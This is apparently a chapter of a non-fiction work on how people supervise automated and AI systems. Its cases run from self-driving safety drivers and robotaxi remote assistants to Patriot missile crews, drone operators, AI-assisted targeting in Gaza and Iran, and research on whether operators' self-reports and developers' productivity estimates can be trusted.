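For *Work with AI and Work for AI* (2023), Chu, Zong and colleagues interviewed 26 people who had worked as safety drivers for eight Chinese companies. Most had previously driven taxis, trucks or ride-hailing cars for a living. The self-driving cars could handle most city driving, but the safety driver had to recognise when the software was about to fail and take over before it did.

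Training did little to help them with this. They learned how to operate the car and the rules of conduct, but usually not how the software worked. One driver had been told that the radar often missed low objects, but found it hard to act on this when an obstacle suddenly appeared. He said the lesson stayed with him after a fright. Another needed about a year to get to know the car well. Each software update could make some of this knowledge obsolete, and the engineers often told drivers only roughly what had changed.

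The drivers also picked up technical knowledge from engineers who rode with them. One driver made friends with engineers who were willing to explain things, hoping they would ask for him on later trips. Information passed less easily from drivers to engineers. A driver had reported a fault at one junction several times, but the car still made the mistake.

These drivers took the physical risk of finding faults that others had made. An engineer working remotely told one driver that a problem was fixed, and the car then nearly hit an obstacle. The drivers also took a legal risk, because if the software broke a traffic law, the penalty points went on the driver's licence. A company might pay compensation, but it couldn't remove the points, which matter to people who drive for a living.

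After an accident, the company might say that a driver who took over at the last moment had helped cause the crash, or that a driver who didn't take over had failed to do his job. Two-thirds of the drivers thought their company's rules on responsibility were unfair. Several said they would take over even if leaving the software in control would clear them of blame. This is close to Elish's moral crumple zone, and the evidence is in some ways better than the evidence from Tempe because these drivers described the rules they worked under before any particular accident.

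Twenty-four of the 26 drivers said that supervising the car took more attention than driving it themselves. This seems to contradict decades of research on monitoring. The drivers worked in busy city traffic and usually stopped for a break within an hour, so they may really have stayed alert. Vasquez, by contrast, was repeating a familiar loop at night in a car that had prompted her to take over once, for a few seconds. But Chu and colleagues acknowledge that drivers may not have wanted to admit to lapses, and Caplinger's case shows that a driver may not remember one.

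Many of the drivers had taken the job for its steady pay and out of enthusiasm for the technology, but they saw little future in it. They expected better software to make them unnecessary, and some feared that younger drivers would replace them before then. One wanted the technology to improve enough to make his work easier, but not so much that he would lose his job.

### Miles and disengagements

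Companies and regulators have often judged self-driving cars by the miles they cover and by disengagements, when automated driving stops and a person takes over. For years, California required companies testing there to report both. By late 2017, Uber was driving 84,000 miles a week, and former employees recall leaders telling them to "crush miles". Americans drive very roughly 90 million miles for each traffic death. At 84,000 miles a week, Uber would have needed about 20 years to drive that far, so its mileage could not have shown that the cars were safe.

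Disengagement counts depend on when drivers choose to take over. Some of the Chinese companies told drivers to intervene at the first sign of trouble, while others told them to wait so that engineers could see what the car would do. Suppose two identical cars each drive 10,000 miles and do something odd 100 times. If one driver takes over 80 times and the other 20 times, the first car has a disengagement every 125 miles and the second every 500. The second car looks four times better only because its driver took more risks.

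A distracted driver also lowers the disengagement count by missing faults that would have led an attentive driver to take over. Vasquez's trip included two disengagements: the brief takeover that the car had requested, and her turn of the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact. An analyst could not have learned from either one that she had looked down 23 times in the last three minutes.

Crash counts have a similar weakness. In the 18 months before Herzberg's death, Uber recorded 37 crashes and other incidents involving cars in automated mode. In 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car, 25 times from behind. The Chinese drivers blamed crashes like these on their own cars' overcautious software, which stopped so readily that other vehicles ran into them. They said they had to watch the road behind as well as the road ahead. Uber's totals do not show whether its software was contributing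 to crashes in the same way.

| Measure | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | Time spent in traffic | Whether the driver was watching |
| Disengagements | Takeovers | Faults the driver overlooked or allowed to continue |
| Crashes | Collisions | Near misses, and sudden braking that led to a collision |
| In-car video | Where the driver looked | What the driver expected the car to do |
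| Interviews | What drivers learned and feared | Lapses they forgot or concealed |

### What car owners think the software can see

Many people now supervise driving software in their own cars without a safety driver's training. *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* (Perry and Ammari, 2026) reports 16 American drivers' accounts of how they made sense of this software. Twelve drove Teslas, and all had owned their cars for at least six months. Supervising the software wasn't their job, but like the Chinese safety drivers, they had to predict a system whose workings they couldn't inspect.

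The drivers' theories were mostly about what the car could perceive. One thought it stopped in crowded streets because there were too many moving things to process. Another thought that on empty roads in Montana the software had too little input to keep going. A third had watched his car swerve around a deer but drive straight at large boxes and potholes. A fourth concluded that the car avoided only objects that looked like traffic cones.

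The theories affected what people did. One man switched the software off in crowded tourist areas. If his theory was right, this made him safer, but he had no way to check. A wrong theory could be dangerous if it led a driver to relax on a road where the car was about to fail. An owner who had seen the car stop for several pedestrians might reasonably conclude that it recognised pedestrians. Nobody could have learned from the driver's seat that Uber's software disregarded a person's earlier positions whenever it reclassified them.

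Perry and Ammari want manufacturers to explain more and to let drivers contribute what they know. The interviews do not show whether the drivers' theories were correct, and people recruited on social media and at charging stations may be unusually interested in their cars. A manufacturer could test the theories against its own logs, for example by checking whether the software failed more often on empty roads.

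### Robotaxis with nobody at the wheel

Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, now carries passengers in cars with nobody in the driver's seat. When a car comes to a confusing scene, it can send a question to a remote assistant, who looks at the camera images and answers or suggests a route. By Waymo's account, the software remains in control throughout. The assistant doesn't have to watch an uneventful road for hours. But like Bainbridge's operator called in by an alarm, the assistant hasn't followed what led up to the problem, and can't feel the car brake or turn to look behind.

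In February 2026, Waymo told Senator Edward Markey that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any one time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. That is one assistant for every 43 cars. Whether this is enough depends on how often the cars need help and how many need it at the same time. If each car needed one minute of help an hour, 50 assistants would be busy on average and 70 might cope, but if 300 cars needed help at once, 230 would have to wait.

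On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's software treats a dark light as a four-way stop, but it sometimes asks a remote human assistant to confirm. The company later wrote that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. It also said that a surge in these requests had created a backlog, and that the delays had added to congestion. A car that waits for an answer and then drives on may not record a disengagement, because nobody has taken control of it.

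These figures come from the company and cover staffing and delays. They do not cover how assistants judge a scene from a few camera images, whether they feel able to say that they don't know, or what happens to them after a wrong answer. Chu and colleagues' questions would be good ones to ask the assistants, particularly the one about responsibility. A wrong answer leaves a record of who gave it and when, but an investigator would also need to know how many other cars were waiting.

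## Drone crews, missile operators and AI-supported targeting

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing all three airmen. Patriot tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and launches interceptors at those it classifies as hostile. The soldiers operating it had a job much like a safety driver's.

### Patriot's automatic mode

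In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, traces the shootdowns to decisions made long before the war. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the launch, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Engineers had adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft, where it is much easier to mistake one object for another. When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army told crews not to use the automatic mode.

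The Army changed its mind after the Gulf War of 1991, when crews used the automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrived too fast for people to manage every step. The Army then trusted the system enough to staff it with less experienced crews and give them less training. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning against this reliance on automation, but could not persuade the people who developed the system and its training.

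In the first shootdown of 2003, Patriot classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar, and the crew fired in self-defence, as the rules allowed. A British inquiry concluded that the aircraft's identification signal had probably failed as well. Commanders then wanted a further check before any launch, so they put the launchers on standby but left the software in automatic mode.

Some days later, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the crews should prepare. He either did not know or did not remember that the batteries were in automatic mode, so a launcher would fire as soon as it was ready. The interceptor flew towards the false track, and its seeker picked up the F-18.

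An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley, an Army psychologist, considers this unfair hindsight, since the crews in both cases had done what the Army trained them to do. The recommendation resembles what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, although here someone within the Army objected to it.

By Hawley's count, two of Patriot's eleven engagements in the war hit friendly aircraft. The software could still have scored very well on an accuracy test. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, pointed out in 2005 that Patriot units had observed friendly aircraft perhaps millions of times during the war. A system that misclassified friendly aircraft once in every million observations would make about two mistakes in two million, and the crew would have to catch both.

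### What Hawley recommended

In 2004 the general in charge of the Army's air defence centre asked Hawley's laboratory how to make crews vigilant at the right moment. He described their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley answered, much as Bainbridge had argued, that nobody can stay vigilant for that long. He argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, even if official policy requires human control and "a warm body" is at the controls.

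Hawley wants crews to accept that the system can be wrong and to learn from experience when to trust it, whereas the Army had told them to trust it without question. Crews also need long practice on difficult cases. The Army had trained them in what its own board called "rote drills", and a crew that knows only the drill fails in unfamiliar situations, just as the software does. Hawley also wants developers to test prototypes with expert users early, while they can still change the design. *Machine Failing* (2024), which compares four military accidents and near-accidents, likewise looks for causes of the Patriot shootdowns in how the military buys and develops software.

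The Army acted on some of this by adding checks before a launch, putting similar incidents into the training and teaching crews to question the system's classifications. But it barely lengthened the training and still moved people to other jobs before they became proficient. Hawley reports that crews testing new software continued to make mistakes like those of 2003, particularly when the test departed from the script.

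Hawley had predicted the problem and been ignored, so he had some interest in being proved right. He also had no comparison group of crews trained differently. But an Army investigator who read the 1992 paper after the war told him that it had predicted everything that happened. Hawley would still keep the automatic mode, because he thinks a crew that distrusts the system and intervenes too much could be overwhelmed when facing many ballistic missiles at once.

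### Moral injury and post-traumatic stress

The crew of an armed drone sees people on its screens, whereas a Patriot crew sees symbols. The drone crew often watches those people for days or weeks before a strike and usually stays to film the result. A pilot flies the aircraft from a base that may be thousands of miles away, and a sensor operator beside the pilot controls the camera and guides the missile. Neither is in physical danger, which led some early commentators to compare the work to a video game.

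Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) is a psychiatric diagnosis that requires exposure to actual or threatened death, serious injury or sexual violence, followed by lasting symptoms such as flashbacks, avoidance and constant alertness. Under the American diagnostic manual, exposure through a screen has counted since 2013 if it is part of the person's work. In 2009 the psychologist Brett Litz and colleagues described moral injury, which is not a diagnosis, as the lasting harm that can come from doing, failing to prevent, witnessing or learning about something that violates one's deepest moral beliefs.

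Fear is typical of PTSD, while guilt and shame are typical of moral injury. A mechanic who survives a rocket attack on an airfield may have PTSD without having done anything wrong. A sensor operator who has guided a missile onto a child may have no flashbacks but be unable to forgive himself or the officers who ordered the strike. Many people have both conditions, but a questionnaire about PTSD symptoms can miss people like the sensor operator.

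### How common the symptoms are

The best-known figure for PTSD among drone operators comes from a survey of 1,084 US Air Force operators, published in 2014 by the psychologist Wayne Chappelle and colleagues. On a standard symptom checklist, 4.3 per cent reported moderate to extreme symptoms in a pattern that met the diagnostic criteria. Chappelle's team compared this with 10 to 18 per cent among troops returning from deployment, and with less than 1 per cent in drone operators' own medical records. Some operators may have hidden their symptoms from military doctors, who can stop them flying, but the checklist may also have counted people whom a doctor would not diagnose.

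Medical records allow a fairer comparison with other pilots. Jean Otto and Bryant Webber (2013) compared 709 Air Force drone pilots with 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft. After they adjusted for differences such as age and earlier deployments, the two groups had similar rates of mental health diagnoses.

For *The contribution of personal and seniority variables*, Gal, Shelef and colleagues (2016) gave five questionnaires to 41 Israeli drone operators, most of whom had watched battlefield scenes. Average scores for depression and anxiety were well below the level that suggests a disorder. A few operators could still have had severe symptoms, and the sample is too small to estimate how many drone operators do.

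*Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields*, a review, is more pessimistic, reporting that PTSD levels among drone operators are comparable with those among some combat troops. It cites a study of US Army operators in which 8.2 per cent developed PTSD within 24 months. That is nearly twice Chappelle's figure, but it counts new cases over two years, whereas Chappelle counted people who had symptoms when surveyed. The Army and the Air Force also use drones differently. The figures do not show that drone crews are generally traumatised, or that distance protects them all.

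### Shifts, staffing and the drive home

Operators surveyed by Chappelle's team ranked other sources of stress above killing. In another survey published in 2014, 1,094 operators, about half of those invited, named too few staff, extra administrative duties, rotating shifts and long hours as their main problems. Almost 11 per cent reported severe distress, but only 1.6 per cent reported severe PTSD symptoms. That same year, the US Government Accountability Office found that the Air Force was short of drone pilots, and pilots in its focus groups said it was hard to combine the work with family life.

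An air force can reduce this kind of strain by hiring more people and fixing their shifts. But the survey asked about ordinary sources of stress, and a routine problem that affects everyone will come up more often than a terrible one that affects a few. In a later study, Chappelle's group found PTSD symptoms more common among drone personnel who felt responsible for the deaths of bystanders. Tired crews may also cope less well with what they see, so the two explanations are compatible.

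In *Drone* (2016), the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson calls the experience of drone operators "remote intimacy". An operator may watch a man play with his children, learn when he gets up and whom he visits, and then kill him and see his relatives collect the body. The man does not know that anyone is watching. The pictures have no sound and are often unclear, so crews fill in the gaps with stories about who the people are and what they intend, and these stories are sometimes wrong.

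A drone pilot in Nevada might have only an hour's drive between a shift and home, and then be expected to help with homework, unable to talk about the day because the work is secret. Soldiers abroad live among people who have been through the same events, and their journey home takes days or weeks. Gusterson's book draws on memoirs, press interviews and other public sources, not on fieldwork inside a drone squadron. People who write memoirs or talk to reporters are probably more troubled than their colleagues, or more proud of what they did, so the book is better evidence of what the work can be like than of how most operators experience it.

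### Lavender and the twenty seconds

Drone crews find and follow people by watching them. Newer AI systems propose whom or what to attack, and the operator's job may be to approve an entry on a list. The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham described such a system in *‘Lavender’*, published by +972 Magazine in April 2024 and based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza.

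According to these officers, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how closely they resembled known militants. At one point, as many as 37,000 people had scores high enough to make them potential targets. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and served as a "rubber stamp". Another, identified as B., said the checks were more careful at first. Common Dreams repeats his statement that a person later had to verify the target "for just a few seconds", mostly to make sure that it was a man.

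Army staff reportedly checked a sample by hand and found that Lavender was right about 90 per cent of the time. If that held for the whole list, as many as 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it were not militants. The 90 per cent figure also depends on who counts as a militant, and Fortune (2024) notes that the data behind the system included some civil defence workers.

At 20 seconds each, one officer could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, the checks would take about 6,200 hours, or 770 eight-hour shifts, which thirty officers could complete in 26 days. Ten minutes is arbitrary and might be far too short. But the calculation suggests that such short checks, if they were typical, reflected what commanders asked for as well as the length of the list.

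The Israeli military disputes the account. In a reply quoted in The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*, it says that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that each target meets the legal definitions. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) observes that the two versions partly agree. In both, software gathers the information and a person then decides, and the dispute is about how thoroughly that person checks. Both could be accurate if the military is describing work as imagined and the officers are describing work as done. The officers are anonymous, and nobody outside the army can say how many of their colleagues worked the same way.

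### Maven in the Iran war

The United States has been more open about its use of AI in the war against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Its Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, combines satellite and drone images, radar signals and intercepted communications on one display. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, quotes the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, as saying that commanders can identify a target, choose how to attack it and order the strike "all from one system". According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before. The White House said US forces had struck more than 13,000 targets after 38 days.

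It is less clear how much of the target selection Maven did. According to Responsible Statecraft, the Washington Post reported that Maven, with help from Anthropic's language model Claude, proposed hundreds of targets, ranked them and supplied coordinates. The New York Times (2026) wrote that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Pentagon policy still requires people to select every target (Defense One, 2026).

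A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. We can't infer from this rate how long anyone had to consider each target, because many people were working at once and had prepared some of the targets long before the war. No public record shows how long a reviewer spent on a typical target, what the reviewer looked at or how many proposals reviewers rejected.

One of the strikes on the first day hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab. The research group Airwars has identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children. The building had once belonged to the neighbouring military base, but by 2016 a fence separated the two. In September, experts commissioned by the UN's human rights body found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the strike was a war crime, the Associated Press reported in *UN-backed experts cite possible U.S. war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026).

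Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, although critics had immediately suspected AI. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that the compound had probably been on a list US analysts had built over decades. Reviewers would have checked it again a day or two before the strike, but their outdated information gave them little reason to doubt it. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, summarising a Los Angeles Times investigation, adds that an analyst had earlier recorded the building as a school in a system not connected to the one used for targeting.

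Defense One, on the other hand, takes the strike as a sign that Maven lets the process move faster than people can check it. Klare describes a preliminary military assessment that the school had been added to an AI-generated list without adequate supervision, but still calls AI's role unclear. These accounts imply different things about the reviewers. The pace of the campaign mattered a great deal if a reviewer had doubts but no time to compare old and new satellite images, but if the map was wrong and nothing on the screen suggested an error, an extra hour with the same map would not have saved the school. No public evidence yet shows which happened.

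Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, describe another incident, which began with a written report. The report, which circulated in the military that spring, warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. It was false and somebody had produced it with AI, but the military started planning a response. Advice to distrust AI is little help to an officer who receives a finished report, unless the report includes an explanation of how it was written.

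### Felt responsibility and the case for the machine

Many critics fear that approving a machine's proposals weakens an operator's sense of responsibility. The operator has not found the target, may not know why the software chose it and has to justify a refusal more often than an approval. Dozens of other people, from the programmers to the pilot, also contribute, and each can think that someone else made the real decision. Klare quotes Nilza Amaral of the research institute Chatham House, who worries that approval could become "a mere formality". Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses made a similar point to Congress in September.

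There is a little direct testimony from people who have used these systems. One officer who had used Lavender told The Guardian that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. "The machine did it coldly," he said. "And that made it easier." His remark supports the critics, since killing had become easier for him, but it also gives a reason to use the machine, because a grieving soldier may see enemies everywhere.

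Supporters also argue that analysts have far more images and messages than they can read, and that software that sorts them could leave people more time for difficult cases and catch human mistakes. Albergotti points out that a simple internet search would have found the school in Minab, and some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that an automatic comparison with public maps could flag such sites for a person to examine. Like the air traffic control assistants who noticed a wrong destination on a paper strip, such a tool would add a check without removing one.

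So far there is more evidence that these systems are fast than that they are accurate or reduce civilian harm. According to Pentagon figures published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and less than 30 per cent of the time in conditions such as bad weather. The system has changed since then. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined Maven's early use in Somalia and found that civilian harm rose after the system was introduced, with no sign that AI had reduced it. The rise might have had other causes, such as a change in the number of strikes or in the rules for approving them, but it does not support the claim that AI made the strikes safer.

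Militaries may use the time that software saves to process more targets instead of checking each one more carefully. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that the military uses these systems mainly to generate as many targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. If reviewing each target takes half as long but the number of targets doubles, the reviewer has no extra time to think.

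### Research with intelligence analysts

A few researchers have worked with the people who use such tools. For the guide *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), staff at Dstl, the British defence ministry's science laboratory, interviewed intelligence experts and watched them work with both old systems and new AI. Some analysts said working with an AI felt like babysitting "a narrow-minded genius", much as the cancer specialists feared becoming AI babysitters.

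The laboratory had first tried experiments. It measured whether analysts got the right answer and how quickly, recorded their speech and heart rate, and asked how demanding they found the task. The experiments helped less than the researchers had hoped, because there were too few analysts for reliable statistics and permission took a long time. More fundamentally, the researchers rarely knew what would have happened if an analyst had made a different judgement.

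Dstl distinguishes puzzles, such as where the enemy's tanks are, from mysteries, such as what a country's foreign policy will be in ten years. Somebody can eventually check the answer to a puzzle, but an analyst working on a mystery can only look for signs and judge how they fit together. An accuracy score therefore makes sense for software that finds tanks. For software that helps with a mystery, there may be no right answer to score it against for years, so the analysts' view of whether it helps them think is some of the only evidence available.

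In *A Naturalistic Investigation of Trust, AI, and Intelligence Work*, Stephen Dorton and Samantha Harper (2022) asked intelligence professionals about real occasions when they had gained or lost trust in an AI tool, an approach related to the critical decision method. Participants most often mentioned the tool's performance and whether it could show how it reached its results. But their trust also depended on other people, such as the developers and the colleagues who used the results, and on whether users had helped to develop the tool. A laboratory test of one person using the tool alone would miss most of these social factors.

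Experiments can include many more people if participants don't have to be analysts. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a human or an AI. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust it slightly, those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. This suggests that very short training courses could lead people to rely on AI too much. But the participants were members of the public, and nobody would die if they misidentified an aircraft.

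### Studying a secret workplace

Targeting cells are harder for researchers to enter than air traffic control, where one ethnographer was able to spend four months with controllers near Paris. The armed forces decide which researchers to admit, what they may ask and what they may publish, and operators who talk without permission risk prosecution. Other researchers cannot return to check the findings. Outsiders therefore rely on several poorer substitutes for fieldwork.

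| Source | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Research by military staff | Hawley on Patriot, Chappelle on drone crews | The employer controls access and may dislike the answer |
| Approved visits | Peter Lee's interviews with British drone crews for *Reaper Force* (2018) | The air force can choose what a visitor sees |
| Anonymous testimony | The officers who described Lavender | Nobody can tell how typical they are |
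| Experiments and simulations | Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft task | The stakes are imaginary |
| Reconstruction from public sources | Airwars on Minab | It shows what happened, not what operators thought |
| Inquiries and transcripts | The Army board on Patriot | They exist mainly for disasters |

In February 2010, a drone crew in Nevada followed three vehicles in the Afghan province of Uruzgan for hours and reported them as a threat. US helicopters then attacked, killing at least 15 civilians. The Los Angeles Times later obtained a transcript of the crew's conversation under freedom of information law. When analysts in Florida, who were watching the same video, reported seeing a child, the crew objected, and the description later shifted to "adolescents". The crew were also eager to find weapons. They were not following a machine's recommendation. The transcript shows how much they wanted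 the vehicles to be hostile, which they might not have remembered in a later interview.

A comparable record may exist for Minab. *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, in The Jerusalem Post, relays a CNN report that investigators have interviewed service members involved in the strike. CNN's text, carried by Egypt Independent, adds that the officer in charge submitted a first version of the findings in April, according to members of Congress. US Central Command, which ran the campaign, has held it since. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* describes how researchers spent months working through public sources to establish the names and ages of the dead. They could not learn from such sources what the reviewers had on their screens.

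## Whether operators' accounts of their own minds can be trusted

If the Minab investigators publish what the reviewing officers told them, readers will have to decide how much to trust it. An officer can be honest and still be mistaken about what he noticed on the screen or why he approved a target. Researchers' methods for finding out what was in an operator's mind differ in how freely the operator can answer.

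### From fixed questions to open ones

The most structured method is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Mica Endsley developed in the 1980s. Situation awareness means, roughly, knowing what is going on. Endsley divides it into three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean and predicting what will happen next.

While an operator works in a simulator, the researcher freezes the simulation at an unpredictable moment, blanks the screens and asks questions at all three levels. An air traffic controller might have to say how high an aircraft is, whether it is following its instructions, and which two aircraft will come too close if nobody intervenes. The researcher checks the answers against the simulator's own data, and the simulation resumes.

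SAGAT's questions have right answers, so they test what operators know, not how much they think they know. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), which brings together 14 earlier reviews, reports that operators' ratings of their own awareness mostly show little or no correlation with their SAGAT scores. Endsley thinks the ratings reflect confidence. People may also rate their awareness more highly when the task has gone well.

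The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), published by Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland in 1988, is based on the operator's opinion. After a task, the operator rates six aspects of it from 0 to 100. On the performance scale, 0 means perfect and 100 means failure, so a high number always means more load. For each of the 15 possible pairs of scales, the operator chooses the one that contributed more to the workload. A scale's weight is the number of times the operator chooses it.

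workload = sum of (rating × weight) ÷ 15

A control room operator might answer like this after an hour of alarms:

| Scale | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Time pressure | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Performance | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Effort | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Frustration | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Total | | 15 | 990 |

The score is 990 ÷ 15 = 66. Many researchers skip the comparisons and take a plain average, which would be about 52 here because the low rating for physical demand would count as much as the others. Researchers have no agreed score above which work becomes unsafe, so the index is most useful for comparing two versions of the same job. Even then, it can miss changes in how people work. The Atlanta controllers who worked without flight strips reported much the same workload as before, although they called up flight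 plans nearly four times as often.

Think-aloud sessions, like those with Allegheny's call screeners and the cancer specialists who used RadPlan, let operators choose their own words. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, who set out the rules in the 1980s, advised researchers not to ask for explanations, because explaining a decision can change how a person makes it. When the operator falls silent, the researcher says only "keep talking". But a dispatcher can't think aloud while talking to a caller, and people tend to go quiet when the work is hardest and may never mention a glance that has become habitual.

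The micro-phenomenological interview gives people the most freedom in what they say, though the interviewer guides them closely. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013) describe an early version, the "elicitation interview", in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* The person chooses a specific moment, such as the last time they dismissed an alert. The interviewer helps them recall what they could see, hear and feel until the memory is vivid. Signs of a vivid memory include slower speech and eyes that drift away from the interviewer.

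The interviewer then takes the person through the same few seconds several times, asking for finer detail each time. The interviewer can ask "What do you look at first?", which doesn't suggest an answer, but not "Why did you choose it?", which invites a theory about the decision instead of a description of it. The critical decision method also goes over one incident repeatedly, but it asks people why they acted as they did.

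### Plausible reasons that are wrong

The best-known case against trusting people's accounts of their own minds is "Telling More Than We Can Know", a 1977 paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one study, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the right-hand pair almost four times as often as the left-hand pair. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it had mattered, nearly all said it had not.

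Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their choices. When people explain a choice, they often give a plausible cause, and outsiders who have only heard about the situation tend to suggest the same one. If a Copenhagen dispatcher said she had ignored an alert because she didn't trust the model, she might be right, or she might only be giving the explanation an outsider would guess.

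Their studies don't show how often people wrongly explain their own behavior in ordinary life, because the researchers chose influences that people were unlikely to suspect. A driver who says he braked because a child ran into the road is probably right.

In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) complained that nobody was continuing this work experimentally. They had introduced a new kind of experiment on what they call choice blindness. A person looks at photographs of two faces and picks the more attractive one. The experimenter then appears to hand over the chosen photograph and asks why the person chose it, but sometimes uses a card trick to hand over the rejected one.

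In the first version, with 120 participants, people detected only about a quarter of the swaps. In the other cases they explained a choice they hadn't made, and sounded as certain and specific as when they explained their real choices. Seeing the other photograph may have changed some people's minds, in which case their reasons could be true of the new preference. In a Lund University thesis, Vogel found that people miss false feedback even when the researcher has told them to look for it. But in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues found signs in people's pupils and behaviour that they may register a swap without reporting it. An operator who says "I didn't notice" could therefore be wrong too.

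### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

Operators' errors about their own performance are easier to demonstrate because researchers can measure that performance. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced software developers completed 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI.

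Beforehand, the developers predicted that AI would cut the time they needed by 24 per cent. Afterwards, they believed it had cut the time by 20 per cent, but tasks had taken 19 per cent longer with AI. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the slowdown is wide, from 2 to 39 per cent, but even a 2 per cent slowdown is far from the 20 per cent reduction they perceived. Perhaps the work seemed quicker because it felt easier.

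The trial tested tools from early 2025, and METR began a second experiment with newer tools that August. It involved 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that ten developers from the original trial took an estimated 18 per cent less time on tasks with AI (interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more). The 47 new developers took an estimated 4 per cent less time (interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more).

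METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger, because many people no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30 and 50 per cent of the participants held back certain tasks to avoid being randomly assigned to do them without AI. One held back tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and developers who ran several agents at once struggled to say how long each task had taken. METR therefore considers the new figures unreliable and is changing the study's design. Its options include shorter, more intensive experiments and tasks that the researchers choose.

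The later results make it likely that AI now saves these developers time, but they don't show that developers have become better at judging how much. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, posted on the forum LessWrong, a participant in the first trial could accept having been slower with AI a few months earlier but found this much harder to believe of the newer models. The participant may well be right, but the developers in the trial were just as sincere when they misjudged AI's effect on their speed.

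In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's earlier trial had measured a slowdown in a period that included March 2025. The survey involved different people and asked about value instead of speed, so both results could be right. But METR's staff gave lower estimates than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the trial, and METR suspects that some of the highest estimates are exaggerated.

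Developers may also be right that they finish more work with AI but overlook the problems this creates for other people, such as colleagues who have to review the code. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, cites records from 22,000 developers in which individual gains persisted, but code review time, bugs and incidents all grew several times faster than those gains.

### What a guided interview can recover

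Petitmengin's team thought that participants in choice-blindness experiments gave poor accounts of their choices partly because nobody had helped them remember. They repeated the experiment with 30 students, using the same photographs. Each student made 15 choices, and after three of them the experimenter swapped the chosen photograph for another. For two of the swaps, the experimenter handed over the wrong photograph and asked for reasons, as in the original experiment. For the third, the experimenter handed over the wrong photograph face down and conducted an elicitation interview before the student turned it over.

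| | Guided interview | Ordinary question |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed immediately | 8 | 5 |
| Clearly identified the swap afterwards | 9 | 4 |
| Gave weaker signs of having noticed | 3 | 7 |
| Never noticed | 5 | 32 |
| Total swaps | 25 | 48 |
| Share noticed | 80% | 33% |

The difference is even larger without the weaker signs, at 68 per cent against 19 per cent. Students answering the ordinary question mostly described the face, saying, for instance, that the woman was smiling. In the guided interviews, students also described what they had done, such as looking at the whole face and then zooming in on the mouth.

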